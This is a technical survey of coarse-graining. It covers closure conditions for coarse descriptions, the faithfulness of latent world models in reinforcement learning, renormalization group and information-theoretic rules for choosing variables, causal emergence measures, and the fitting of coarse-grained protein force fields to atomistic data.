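A coarse description is causally closed if the machine that predicts its future from the coarse past and the machine that predicts it from the fine past have matching states. Every distinction that matters for the coarse future is then visible at the coarse level. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure, in which knowing the fine past does not improve predictions of the coarse future made from the coarse past. Computational closure requires only that the fine causal state determine the coarse causal state. One can then build the coarse machine by merging states of the fine machine, which gives a commuting diagram for the models instead of the states.

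For coarse variables that depend only on the present fine state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse isn't true. The first version of the three-state chain shows this. Its coarse causal states are just A and B, which the fine state determines, so it is computationally closed. But the average uncertainty about the next group is 0.888 bits given the present group and 0.868 bits given the present fine state. The fine state therefore adds 0.02 bits of information about the next group, so the chain is not informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a four-state chain produces a coarse record indistinguishable from coin flips, although the fine state determines the next coarse state, so the gap is a full bit.

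This matches the two kinds of lumpability. Under mild conditions, grouping a process's causal states gives an informationally closed description if the grouping is strongly lumpable, and a computationally closed one if it is weakly lumpable. Informational closure is more robust because it depends on the transition probabilities, while computational closure can fail if the system departs from its usual distribution. Someone planning to intervene should therefore look for informational closure. For example, always putting the system into A1 would upset the equal mix that the first version's constant 0.4 depends on.

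Informational closure still allows predictions at the coarse level to use past coarse states as well as the current one. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c and d, with a and b grouped as A and c and d as B. A single A doesn't determine whether A or B comes next, but two in a row mean the system is in b, so B comes next. Two successive coarse states always determine all later ones, so the process is informationally closed although the chain isn't lumpable. The total in the unequal tanks behaves the same way.

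A closed description is not necessarily useful. A constant and a variable that records pure noise both pass the test, so choosing among closed descriptions requires another criterion, such as effective information. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causal states are difficult to estimate for large systems. The term "causal" is also safe only if the fine description includes everything relevant. If it doesn't, matching machines still show that the coarse process predicts its own future well, but it may not predict the effects of an intervention.

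Some large systems have a closed level that people can find by hand. One of the paper's examples is the Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and retrieves the one closest to its input. The probabilities for every neuron's next state depend only on how similar the present activity is to each stored pattern. A few similarity scores are therefore enough to predict what those scores will be later, however many neurons the network has.

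### The same test for models that learn to act

The test is stricter for a system that someone controls, because the coarse state must predict what happens under every available action. Researchers usually describe such systems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. This definition applies strong lumpability to each action and also requires equal rewards. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* lists bisimulation among the many terms associated with lumping.

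An MDP homomorphism maps a fine decision process to a coarse one while preserving transitions and rewards. It can relabel actions as well as merge states. For example, when a cart balances a pole, the pole leaning left is the mirror image of the pole leaning right, so a homomorphism can merge the two states if it also swaps pushing left with pushing right.

A latent world model tries to learn a suitable state from data. An encoder turns observations such as camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts how the latent state changes under each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let f be the environment's true rule, r the map from the true state s to the latent state, and F the learned rule. For every state s and action a,

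F(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),

and r must give different latent states to different true states. The first condition is the commuting diagram with an action added. The second excludes any loss of information, so it rules out bisimulations and homomorphisms that merge states.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode, receives the recorded actions and predicts H steps ahead without seeing any further observations. They then compare its prediction ẑ with z, the latent state that the encoder produces from what actually happened:

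LRC(H) = 1 − (sum of |z − ẑ|² over episodes) / (sum of |z − z̄|² over episodes),

where z̄ is the average latent state at that step. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores zero. A model could also score well by encoding almost nothing, so they separately trained small networks to recover the true positions and velocities from the latent state.

They tested three families of models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards but does not reconstruct observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. The three environments were Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher. In Pendulum, the task is to swing a pole upright. In CartPole, it is to do this by moving a cart, and in Reacher, it is to touch a target with a two-jointed arm. The true state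 takes only three, five and six numbers, respectively. They trained each family on the true state and, separately, on images.

Models that earned high reward often predicted poorly. On CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 that received one image at a time plus the true velocities earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned from the true state. Its LRC was 79.5% at ten steps but only 5% at 30 steps, which is less than a second of simulated time. LeWM, when trained on images, had a higher LRC at ten steps, 96.7%, but earned a reward of only 151, probably because swinging the pole up requires planning much further ahead.

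Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. Their evidence is strongest for models that learn from images. But when LeWM received the true state as input, it kept an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps on CartPole and earned a reward of 757, so at least one model combined good control with accurate prediction.

The decoding tests show that part of the problem is recovering velocity from images. The researchers expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a network trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% and differed little between models trained on states and models trained on images. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were much larger for models trained on images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so it isn't a closed description, and a model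 has to infer velocity from earlier images. When the researchers cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three images to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%.

Supplying the true velocities reduced that error to between 1 and 2% and raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8% when the model saw three images. But DreamerV3's LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, so missing velocities can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the true state with a reversible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. LeWM still solved CartPole with one layer of scrambling but failed with two.

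### Whether a task-specific model needs the full state

Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state should fit its purpose instead of preserving as much as possible. A model used for control needs only the distinctions that affect rewards and the choice of action. MuZero learns to plan successfully without reconstructing its observations, and it discards much of the information in them. By this standard, requiring a different latent state for every true state penalises models for discarding irrelevant distinctions, as a good coarse description should. A CartPole model that merged mirror-image states could plan perfectly and still fail the second condition.

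Preserving the full state is useful because it doesn't depend on the task. A model that does so can be used for a new goal in the same environment, while a model trained for one reward may have discarded information required for the next. Preserving the full state also requires little extra in these environments. Apart from the symmetry between mirror-image states, nearly every number in CartPole's state affects how to swing the pole up, so discarding any of them would have done little to help TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3.

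It therefore makes sense to treat the two conditions separately. The second is a choice about scope, and it is reasonable to build a task-specific model that doesn't meet it. The first applies to any state claimed to be closed, however coarse, but LRC may be too strict a measure of it for a task-specific model. LRC counts errors in every part of the latent state, including parts that have no effect on reward or action. In a simulation with a perfect transition rule, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that noise in the encoder alone could severely worsen LRC while reward stayed high. An agent that observes its surroundings again and replans at each step can also correct its errors before they build up.

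A fairer way to test a task-specific model would be to have its makers name the quantities it is supposed to track, such as future reward, and then compare its predictions of them with what happens after 10 or 30 steps. A model that passes provides a usable coarse description for that task over that horizon. High reward alone doesn't show that the description is usable, because the agent's policy may be compensating for a poor model.

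## Choosing which variables to keep

Closure alone doesn't determine which variables to keep. To choose among them, physicists have long used the renormalization group (RG), a procedure that repeatedly coarse-grains a system and tracks which quantities become more or less important. Newer rules score candidate variables directly, either by how much information they carry about distant parts of the system or by how tightly their present values constrain what happens next.

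### Summing out every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model of a magnet, a long row of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbours tend to align, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)).

The coupling K is the strength of this tendency relative to the temperature, so heating the magnet lowers K.

Suppose we keep only the odd-numbered spins. To find their distribution, we add up the probabilities for both values of every even-numbered spin, a step called decimation. The spin s₂ appears only in the factor exp(Ks₂(s₁ + s₃)). Adding the values of this factor for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ gives the same ratio if e^(2K′) = cosh(2K), so

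K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K), or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

*Towards quantifying information flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) uses the first form, and *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) uses the second. The remaining spins form another Ising chain with twice the spacing and a weaker coupling, and this coarse model gives their distribution exactly. In a long chain, the average product of two spins r places apart is (tanh K)^r. Decimation turns spins that were two places apart into neighbours, so tanh K is squared.

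If the coupling K starts at 1, three steps reduce it to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After the third step, one spin in eight remains, and the average product of neighbouring spins has fallen from 0.76 to 0.11, so neighbours are almost independent.

### Fixed points and universality

A fixed point is a set of couplings that a coarse-graining step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they all align. Near K = 0, K′ is roughly K², so a coupling of 0.1 becomes 0.01. Near perfect alignment, each step roughly doubles e^(−2K), the natural measure of disorder. A quantity is relevant at a fixed point if its small departures from that point grow with each step, and irrelevant if they shrink. The coupling is therefore irrelevant at K = 0, while disorder is relevant at perfect alignment. Because disorder grows with each step,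 a chain at any temperature above absolute zero looks disordered at large enough scales.

Models with more parameters show why this matters. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, consider random images whose probabilities depend on parameters y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. The parameter y₀ multiplies the squared brightness, y₁ the squared gradient, and later ones multiply squares of higher derivatives. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels and rescaling changes each parameter to

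yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ.

With b = 2, each step quadruples y₀, leaves y₁ the same (physicists call such a parameter marginal), and cuts y₂ to a quarter. After five steps, y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value, so two collections of images that differ only in y₂ and later parameters are nearly impossible to tell apart.

The same reasoning explains why different materials can share large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. Their atoms may interact in different ways, but if all the differences are irrelevant, repeated coarse-graining takes the materials to the same fixed point. For instance, some magnets and fluids follow the same power laws near their critical points, where correlations extend over all distances.

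### When decimation stops working

Decimation works well in the chain because each discarded spin has only two neighbours, but on a square lattice each has four. At K = 0.44, close to the critical coupling, summing out a spin gives a factor of 5.98 if its four neighbours agree, 2.83 if one differs from the rest, and 2 if they split evenly. Equal couplings between every pair of these four neighbours cannot reproduce all three factors, because the drop from 5.98 to 2.83 requires a coupling of 0.125 and the drop from 2.83 to 2 requires 0.173. The coarse model therefore also needs an interaction among all four spins, and further decimation steps create more kinds of interaction.

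The physicist Leo Kadanoff instead divided the lattice into blocks of 2 × 2 spins and replaced each block with one spin pointing in the majority direction. This rule suits the Ising model, but for many systems nobody knows in advance what the block variable should be. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) concludes that no single transformation works for every problem and that the choice should depend on the system.

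### Information about distant surroundings

*Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) proposes a general rule for choosing block variables. Let V be the spins in a block and E everything beyond a buffer zone around it. The coarse variable H, computed from V, should maximise the mutual information I(H;E). The buffer excludes information that the block shares only with its immediate neighbours.

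The rule can be checked by hand on the chain, where it selects decimation. At K = 1, a block of two neighbouring spins, separated from the rest of the chain by one buffer spin on each side, carries 0.469 bits of information about everything beyond the buffer. If a single coarse spin has to represent the block, the best choice is to copy one of the two spins, which keeps 0.356 bits. Taking the majority direction and tossing a coin when the spins disagree keeps 0.347 bits.

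Koch-Janusz and Ringel applied this method to larger systems using restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), simple neural networks with a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units. One RBM learned the distribution of the block alone, and another learned the distribution of the block with its surroundings. They used both distributions to estimate I(H;E) and trained a third network to increase that estimate. For a 2 × 2 block of the two-dimensional Ising model, one hidden unit developed equally strong connections to all four spins, so it matched Kadanoff's block variable.

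They then repeated the procedure up to four times on lattices of 128 × 128 spins, choosing new variables at each step. Systems that started below the critical temperature moved towards order, and hotter ones moved towards disorder. The temperature separating the two groups was within 1% of the exact critical temperature. They also estimated the exponent that describes how the correlation length grows near the critical point. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

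A harder test was the dimer model, in which short links cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one link. Its large-scale behaviour depends on patterns that act like electric fields, which physicists had identified through a mathematical mapping. The network learned these fields from sample configurations alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of strongly coupled spins that did not interact with the dimers or with other pairs. These pairs created an obvious regular pattern, but the network's weights on them were zero because they carried no information about distant sites.

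Lenggenhager and colleagues explain why this rule tends to produce simple coarse models. They prove that if H keeps all of V's information about E, coarse-graining does not increase the range of the interactions. In one dimension, fixing such a coarse variable makes the regions to its left and right independent, so no interaction can jump over it. (A similar independence condition appears in natural latents, variables proposed for translating between models.)

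The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-spin block, copying one spin loses about a quarter of the available information, yet the coarse chain still has only nearest-neighbour interactions. When H has to lose information, there is no general proof that keeping more makes the coarse model simpler. In the Ising chain, however, Lenggenhager and colleagues found that long-range and many-spin interactions weakened as H kept more information.

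### The information bottleneck

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule is closely related to the information bottleneck, a method from compression theory. It takes data V and a second variable E that defines what matters, then looks for the compressed variable H that minimises

I(V;H) − βI(H;E).

The first term penalizes everything H retains, and the second rewards information about E. If β is small, the best H keeps nothing. As β increases past a series of critical values, H begins to track one feature of the data, then another.

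Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, show that when E is the distant surroundings, the feature that appears first is the most relevant quantity in the RG sense. They consider a system with short-range interactions on a long cylinder. Each quantity has a scaling dimension Δ, which measures how fast its correlations fade with distance, and a lower Δ makes a quantity more relevant. Across a buffer of length L_B on a cylinder of circumference L, the quantity's contribution shrinks by a factor of

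e^(−2πΔL_B/L).

In the critical two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy density. A buffer as long as the circumference therefore leaves 46% of the magnetisation's contribution but only 0.2% of the energy density's. Gordon and colleagues prove that with a wide enough buffer, the best H depends on the block only through its most relevant quantity. They also predict that H starts to retain information at β = e^(4πΔL_B/L), which is about 4.8 for this example. Their theory showed excellent agreement with numerical solutions for a cylinder three spins around, where H tracked the magnetisation.

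If H can take only a fixed number of values and β is very large, the bottleneck becomes Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule. The link to physical relevance comes from the choice of E, not from compression. If V were a photograph and E its label, "cat" or "dog", the same method would keep the features that distinguish cats from dogs, whatever their scale.

### Whether deep learning performs renormalization

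A deep network also processes its input in stages, and its later layers often represent larger or more abstract features. In 2014 Mehta and Schwab argued that the similarity is more than superficial. They studied deep networks made of stacked restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), in which the hidden units of one RBM supply the data for the next. Training adjusts each RBM so that its distribution over visible units comes close to the distribution of its data.

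They matched this to a version of RG due to Kadanoff, which couples physical spins v to new coarse spins h through an adjustable function T(v,h). Ideally, T should leave the system's free energy unchanged. The free energy is −ln Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−H(v)) over all configurations and H(v) is the energy of the physical spins. If E(v,h) is the energy function of the RBM, Mehta and Schwab set

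T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h).

The coarse spins in the RG scheme and the hidden units of the RBM then have the same distribution.

They also trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples of a 40 × 40 Ising model just above its critical temperature. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours. After training, each hidden unit still responded to a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's blocks. However, training included a penalty that pushed connections towards zero, which also encourages each unit to use only a few spins.

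In 2016 Lin and Tegmark objected that a transformation can preserve the free energy without reproducing the distribution of the data, and they constructed a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, agreed with the general point but replied that their mapping requires a stronger condition:

Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v.

A system with two physical states, each with probability ½, shows the difference. If the sum is 1.5 for one state and 0.5 for the other, its average is 1, so the free energy stays the same, but the states' probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Lin and Tegmark's counterexample violated the stronger condition in this way, so it did not refute the mapping. Schwab and Mehta conceded that one of their 2014 equations mistakenly treated the two conditions as equivalent, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

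Even after the reply, the mapping shows that a perfectly trained network defines some coarse-graining, but not that the coarse-graining is good. The stronger condition requires only that e^T be a probability distribution for h given v. Coarse variables set by coin tosses also satisfy it, although they keep no information about v.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues raise a related objection that Schwab and Mehta's comment does not address. RG discards detail on the assumption that only large-scale behaviour matters, so someone has to specify the features of interest. This makes it similar to supervised learning, where the training data include the answers. An RBM trained to imitate its data has no such specification. This makes a practical difference in the dimer model, where Koch-Janusz and Ringel report that an RBM trained in the standard way on the same samples found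 patterns orthogonal to the correct ones. They conclude that standard RBMs do not generally perform RG.

Other comparisons reach similar conclusions. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) trained an RBM on Ising data and found important differences between a single layer and a single RG step. Erdmenger and colleagues point out that the formal analogy holds for any hierarchical probabilistic model and does not explain how networks learn, since training adjusts the couplings whereas RG derives them from the original ones. They also measured how far the distribution moves from its starting point with each RG step and with each layer of a random network. In both cases, the distance rose and then levelled off. This similarity is weak evidence that the two processes have much in common, because the distance for the Ising model showed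 no sign of the phase transition.

Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, designed a network that does perform a form of RG. It alternates steps that reduce correlations with steps that pass on only one variable in four. Every step is reversible, so the network can also generate fine configurations from coarse ones. On a 16 × 16 Ising lattice, each of the four top-level variables responded to a separate region. Simulating the network's variables soon gave the correct magnetic correlations, while a direct simulation of the same length had not reached equilibrium. Li and Wang caution that these variables need not match those of conventional RG, because training aims for independent variables rather than a fixed point.

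Researchers have since moved from asking whether networks perform RG to using RG to analyse them. For example, *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) is about universality in learning and about scaling laws, the regular relations between a network's error and its size or amount of training data. Success in this work would not show that ordinary training finds the variables RG would keep, which is the strong reading of the 2014 claim. The dimer model is a counterexample to that reading, at least for RBMs.

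### Effective information

The rules so far concern a system's statistics at one time. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 to judge coarse variables by their causal effects instead. Their measure, effective information (EI), is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when someone sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, give a formula that, for a system with n states, becomes

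EI = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and p̄ⱼ is its average over all starting states i. EI is high when each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. If a coarse description has a higher EI than the fine one, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

Suppose a system has four states, where each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability and the fourth always leads to itself. If we set the state uniformly at random, all four next states are equally likely, which gives an uncertainty of 2 bits. Once we know the present state, the remaining uncertainty is log₂3, or 1.58 bits, for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth, an average of 1.19 bits. EI is the difference, 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states, the coarse system has two states that each lead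 to themselves, and its EI is 1 bit. The grouping is strongly lumpable, so the coarse model predicts its own future correctly, and its higher EI makes it appear causally stronger than the fine-grained model.

Critics object to using a uniform distribution at each level. Setting the fine states uniformly puts the system in the large group three-quarters of the time, while setting the coarse states uniformly puts it there half the time, so the two calculations describe different experiments. If we weight the fine states 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, so that each group has a weight of one half, both levels have 1 bit of mutual information. If we keep the fine states uniform and weight the groups 3/4 and 1/4 to match, both levels have 0.81 bits. Grouping the states therefore doesn't increase the mutual information under either weighting.

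In general, coarse-graining can't increase mutual information when the weights match, because processing a variable never adds information about another one. Groups of equal size provide a further check, since uniform weights then match automatically. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) describes eight states in two groups of four, a case where EI detects no causal emergence.

Hoel argues in defence that interventions belong to a level of description. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb gives the switch's two positions equal weight, however many arrangements of atoms realise each one. Hoel also compares coarse-graining to the codes engineers use to send messages through a noisy channel. Both group states so that noise within a group no longer matters.

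This is a good defence of using uniform weights for a coarse model, but it doesn't show that the coarse level has causal influence the fine level lacks. In the four-state system, 1 bit is the most that any choice of weights can achieve at the fine level, and grouping the states is a convenient way to find weights that reach this maximum. That is useful for someone who wants a reliable set of controls, regardless of what it implies about emergence.

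### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

Hoel's revised theory replaces EI with a score based on sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when that cause is absent. The score is their sum minus one, averaged over transitions. An alternative version uses entropies and equals EI divided by log₂n, the maximum EI for a system with n states.

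In the four-state example with uniform weights, the entropy version of the measure rises from 0.41 at the fine level to 1 after grouping. With matched weights, it still rises from 0.5 to 1, and the version based on sufficiency and necessity rises from 0.6 to 1. This supports Hoel's claim that the new measure doesn't depend on changing the distribution of interventions. But when the weights match, the number of bits is the same at both levels. The entropy version rises only because the coarse description has fewer states to distinguish, and sufficiency rises because the coarse effect is less specific. Grouping therefore increases reliability per state but not total influence.

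The theory also now measures the contributions of multiple levels instead of selecting a single best one. Along a path of successive groupings, it excludes those whose dynamics are inconsistent with the fine system and measures how much each remaining level raises the score. Hoel calls the spread of these gains emergent complexity and measures it by their entropy. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one with more intermediate structure had an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits, and the other had 1.67 bits.

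Results still depend on the chosen path, and searching all groupings quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Four states have 15 possible groupings, eight have 4,140, and twenty have about 52 trillion. Hoel therefore suggests approximate methods for larger systems. EI is still used in methods such as NIS+, which learns coarse variables from data by maximising EI. Yang and colleagues describe this method and report that the resulting models tend to work better on unfamiliar data. Their own contribution is to identify variables that have an effect only in combination. For example, if an output is 1 exactly when two input bits differ, neither bit alone carries any information about it, but together they determine it. A coarse variable that records whether the bits differ keeps that entire effect.

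### When the rules choose different variables

These rules can lead to opposite choices even in a simple system. Suppose many separate blocks each contain two bits. The frozen bit never changes, and its value in one block is unrelated to its value in any other. The shared bit has the same value in every block, set by a new coin toss at each step. If a coarse model can keep only one bit per block, the rules give the following results.

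| Rule | What it rewards | Bit it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| RG relevance | Influence that lasts as the scale grows | Shared |
| Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule | Information about distant surroundings | Shared |
| Information bottleneck | Information about a chosen variable E | Depends on E |
| Effective information | A large effect of the present state on the next | Frozen |
| Causal Emergence 2.0 | Reliable and specific effects | Frozen |

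The shared bit gives 1 bit of information about the state of every other block and none about the next moment, while the frozen bit gives 1 bit about the next moment and none about the other blocks. We can't use closure to choose between them, because fine detail can't improve the prediction of either one.

Liu and Zhang make the same point about measures of emergence in general, which can each rank the same system differently. They define emergence relative to a coarse-graining map and a property that the map is supposed to improve. In one of their examples, two polygons with 81 vertices are each reduced to 9. Two measures of symmetry both improve for the first polygon, but for the second, one improves and one worsens. Both polygons lose the same amount of detail, so that can't explain the difference.

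The information bottleneck is the most flexible of these rules because its user chooses the variable E. For the large-scale structure of a material in equilibrium, E should be the distant surroundings. For forecasting, it should be the quantity to be forecast at the required time. For control, choosing E is not enough. The data should also come from interventions with stated weights, because changing the weights alone can change the result, as the four-state system shows.

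## Fitting a coarse model of molecules to atomic data

A coarse model of a molecule replaces groups of atoms with single particles called beads. Chemists often choose the groups by hand and fit the forces between the beads to data from atomistic simulations, which follow every atom of a protein and the surrounding water in steps of a few femtoseconds. The coarse model has fewer particles to follow and can take longer steps because the fastest vibrations are gone.

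### From atoms to beads

The coarse-graining map C makes each bead's position a weighted average of atomic positions. *Progress toward a better BOCS* (Lesniewski, DeLyser and Noid, 2026) considers maps in which each atom contributes to at most one bead. If all the weight is on one atom, the bead sits on that atom. The protein models below place beads this way on one to five atoms in each residue, the repeating unit of the protein chain, and discard the water.

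The map determines what the coarse potential should be. At temperature T, an atomic arrangement r with energy u(r) has an equilibrium probability proportional to e^(−u(r)/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up these probabilities over every atomic arrangement that gives the same bead arrangement R leads to the potential of mean force:

W(R) = −kT ln Σ e^(−u(r)/kT), summed over all r with C(r) = R.

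The sum becomes an integral when positions are continuous. Suppose bead arrangement A has one atomic arrangement with energy 0, while B has 100, each with an energy of 3 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). At 300 kelvin, kT is 0.596 kcal/mol, so W is 0 for A and 3 − 0.596 × ln 100, or about 0.25 kcal/mol, for B. Each atomic arrangement in B is about 150 times less likely than the one in A, but there are 100 of them, so the molecule spends about 40% of its time in B.

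A coarse model is thermodynamically consistent if its equilibrium distribution matches the atomic distribution after coarse-graining. This requires its potential U to equal W, apart from a constant. Nobody can compute W directly for a protein in water, because the sum runs over the positions of thousands of atoms. W is also complicated, because discarding the water creates interactions among many beads at once, just as summing out a spin on a square lattice creates an interaction among its four neighbours. Neural networks can represent such interactions, but the simple formulas in older coarse models mostly could not.

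### Force matching

The slope of W is easier to estimate than W itself. If we hold the beads still and average the force that the atoms exert on them, we get the mean force, which is −∇W. Force matching trains a potential on the forces recorded in an atomistic simulation by minimising

L = average of |f(r) − F(R)|²,

where f(r) is the atomic force projected onto the beads and F = −∇U is the model's force. Chen, Görlich and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sampling for Efficient Learning of Coarse-Grained Machine Learning Potentials*, split this loss into two parts. With f̄(R) for the mean force,

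L = average of |f(r) − f̄(R)|² + average of |f̄(R) − F(R)|².

The cross term vanishes because f − f̄ averages to zero for each bead arrangement. The first part is noise from the discarded atoms. It depends on the map, and improving the model cannot reduce it. The second part is the model's error.

Suppose three equally likely atomic arrangements share one bead arrangement and exert forces of 9, 2 and −5 on a bead. The mean force is 2. A model that correctly predicts this mean still has a mean squared error loss of 32.7, while one that predicts 3 has a loss of 33.7. Detecting this small difference during training takes many samples.

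A simulation spends nearly all its time in stable states, so it provides few samples of the barriers between them. But errors in the slope of W on these barriers affect the difference in W between two stable states, which is the sum of the slopes along the path from one to the other. A slope error of 0.1 kcal/mol per ångström over a 10-ångström path adds up to 1 kcal/mol. At 300 K, this changes the ratio of the two populations by a factor of more than five.

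Chen and colleagues add a bias to the atomistic simulation that pushes the beads over barriers, then recompute the forces without the bias. If the bias depends only on the bead positions, it changes how often each bead arrangement occurs but not how the atoms are distributed within it. The mean force for each arrangement therefore stays the same, provided the discarded atoms have time to settle. For capped alanine, a small molecule represented by ten beads, models trained on 500 nanoseconds of ordinary simulation gave almost no probability to one of its stable states. Models trained on 10 nanoseconds of strongly biased simulation recovered that state. The method requires knowing which motions to push, which is harder for a protein.

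### Other ways to fit the potential

Score matching needs no forces. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability, and at equilibrium it equals the mean force divided by kT. In units where kT = 1, score matching minimises the average over the data of

|∇U|² − 2∇²U,

where ∇²U measures the potential's curvature. For a spring with U = ½ax², the loss is a²s² − 2a, where s² is the mean of x² in the data. It is lowest at a = 1/s², the correct stiffness. But the data must follow the equilibrium distribution, so biased samples will not do without reweighting, and calculating the curvature of a neural network takes a lot of memory and time.

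Relative entropy minimisation compares whole distributions. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the atomic data, where p is the coarse-grained atomic probability of a bead arrangement and q is the model's. The divergence changes with a parameter θ at the rate

(average of ∂U/∂θ in the atomic data − average of ∂U/∂θ in the coarse model) / kT.

For the spring, training continues until the model's average x² matches the data's. Computing the model's average requires simulating the coarse model again as its parameters change.

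Mean force matching removes the noise from force matching. For each bead arrangement in the training set, it holds the beads fixed, simulates the other atoms and averages the force on the beads before training.

| Method | Atomic data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Force matching | Equilibrium or suitably biased arrangements, with forces | Many samples to average out the noise |
| Mean force matching | Average forces for fixed bead arrangements | A separate atomistic simulation for each arrangement |
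| Score matching | Equilibrium arrangements | Calculating curvature |
| Relative entropy | Equilibrium arrangements | Repeated coarse simulations |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough potential, all four methods lead to W. The choice between them matters because data and computing time are limited.

### Averaging the forces before training

Chen and colleagues considered constrained simulations too demanding to run for enough bead arrangements. Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff ran them for 1,000 protein domains (compact parts of proteins that fold independently) and found that the simulations saved computing time overall (*Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching*, 2026).

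Mean force matching used simulations from about 20 starting structures per domain. Each simulation held three backbone atoms fixed in every residue and let the remaining atoms move, usually for 2 to 4 nanoseconds, until the uncertainty in the average force was small enough. This gave about 20,000 mean forces. Force matching and score matching used a million frames from unconstrained simulations, which started from the same structures and ran for 300 to 400 nanoseconds per domain. Mean force matching therefore needed 50 times fewer samples and 87% less atomistic simulation.

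The test set consisted of mean forces from 50 domains that were not in the training data. With a network called MACE, the mean squared error was 26.4 (kcal/mol/Å)² for mean force matching, 34.6 for force matching and 38.9 for score matching. The order was the same for two other networks. Training on 2,000 mean forces gave a lower error than training on 750,000 instantaneous forces.

The test forces came from the same kind of short constrained simulation as the training forces. If side chains need longer than a few nanoseconds to rearrange, both sets contain the same bias, and the test would not reveal it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that slow side chains may bias the training forces. Their folding tests provide a more independent check.

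Those tests compared the models' free-energy surfaces, which are maps of W along a few chosen coordinates, with surfaces from long atomistic simulations of two proteins, Trp-cage (20 residues) and BBA (28 residues). Neither protein was in the training set. The best results came from training on an enlarged set of about 100,000 mean forces, so the 50-fold saving doesn't apply to them. Trained on this set, MACE and another network, eSEN, reproduced Trp-cage's main states. Models trained by force matching or score matching couldn't reliably distinguish folded from unfolded states. On BBA, MACE trained on mean forces stabilised both the protein's helix and its hairpin, while the versions trained by the other two methods stabilised only the helix.

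The surfaces still differed quantitatively from the atomistic ones, especially near transition states, the rarely visited arrangements at the tops of barriers. The networks are also too slow to give a large speed-up over atomistic simulation. Anyone who changes the beads has to recompute every mean force.

### One potential for many proteins

A coarse potential is more useful if it works for proteins outside its training data. *Multiscale Coarse-Graining of the Protein Energy Landscape* (Hills, Lu and Voth, 2010) used force matching to build a potential for any protein sequence, but the potential gave some misfolded structures energies similar to that of the correct one. *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics* (2023) describes a single neural potential for twelve proteins, trained on about 9 milliseconds of atomistic simulation of the same proteins.

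Charron, Bonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model*, used force matching to train a model on 50 small protein domains and about 1,200 pairs of short fragments. The model kept five atoms per residue. The variety of molecules was small, but the training data contained more than 35 million frames, with 100,000 for each domain and 27,000 for each pair.

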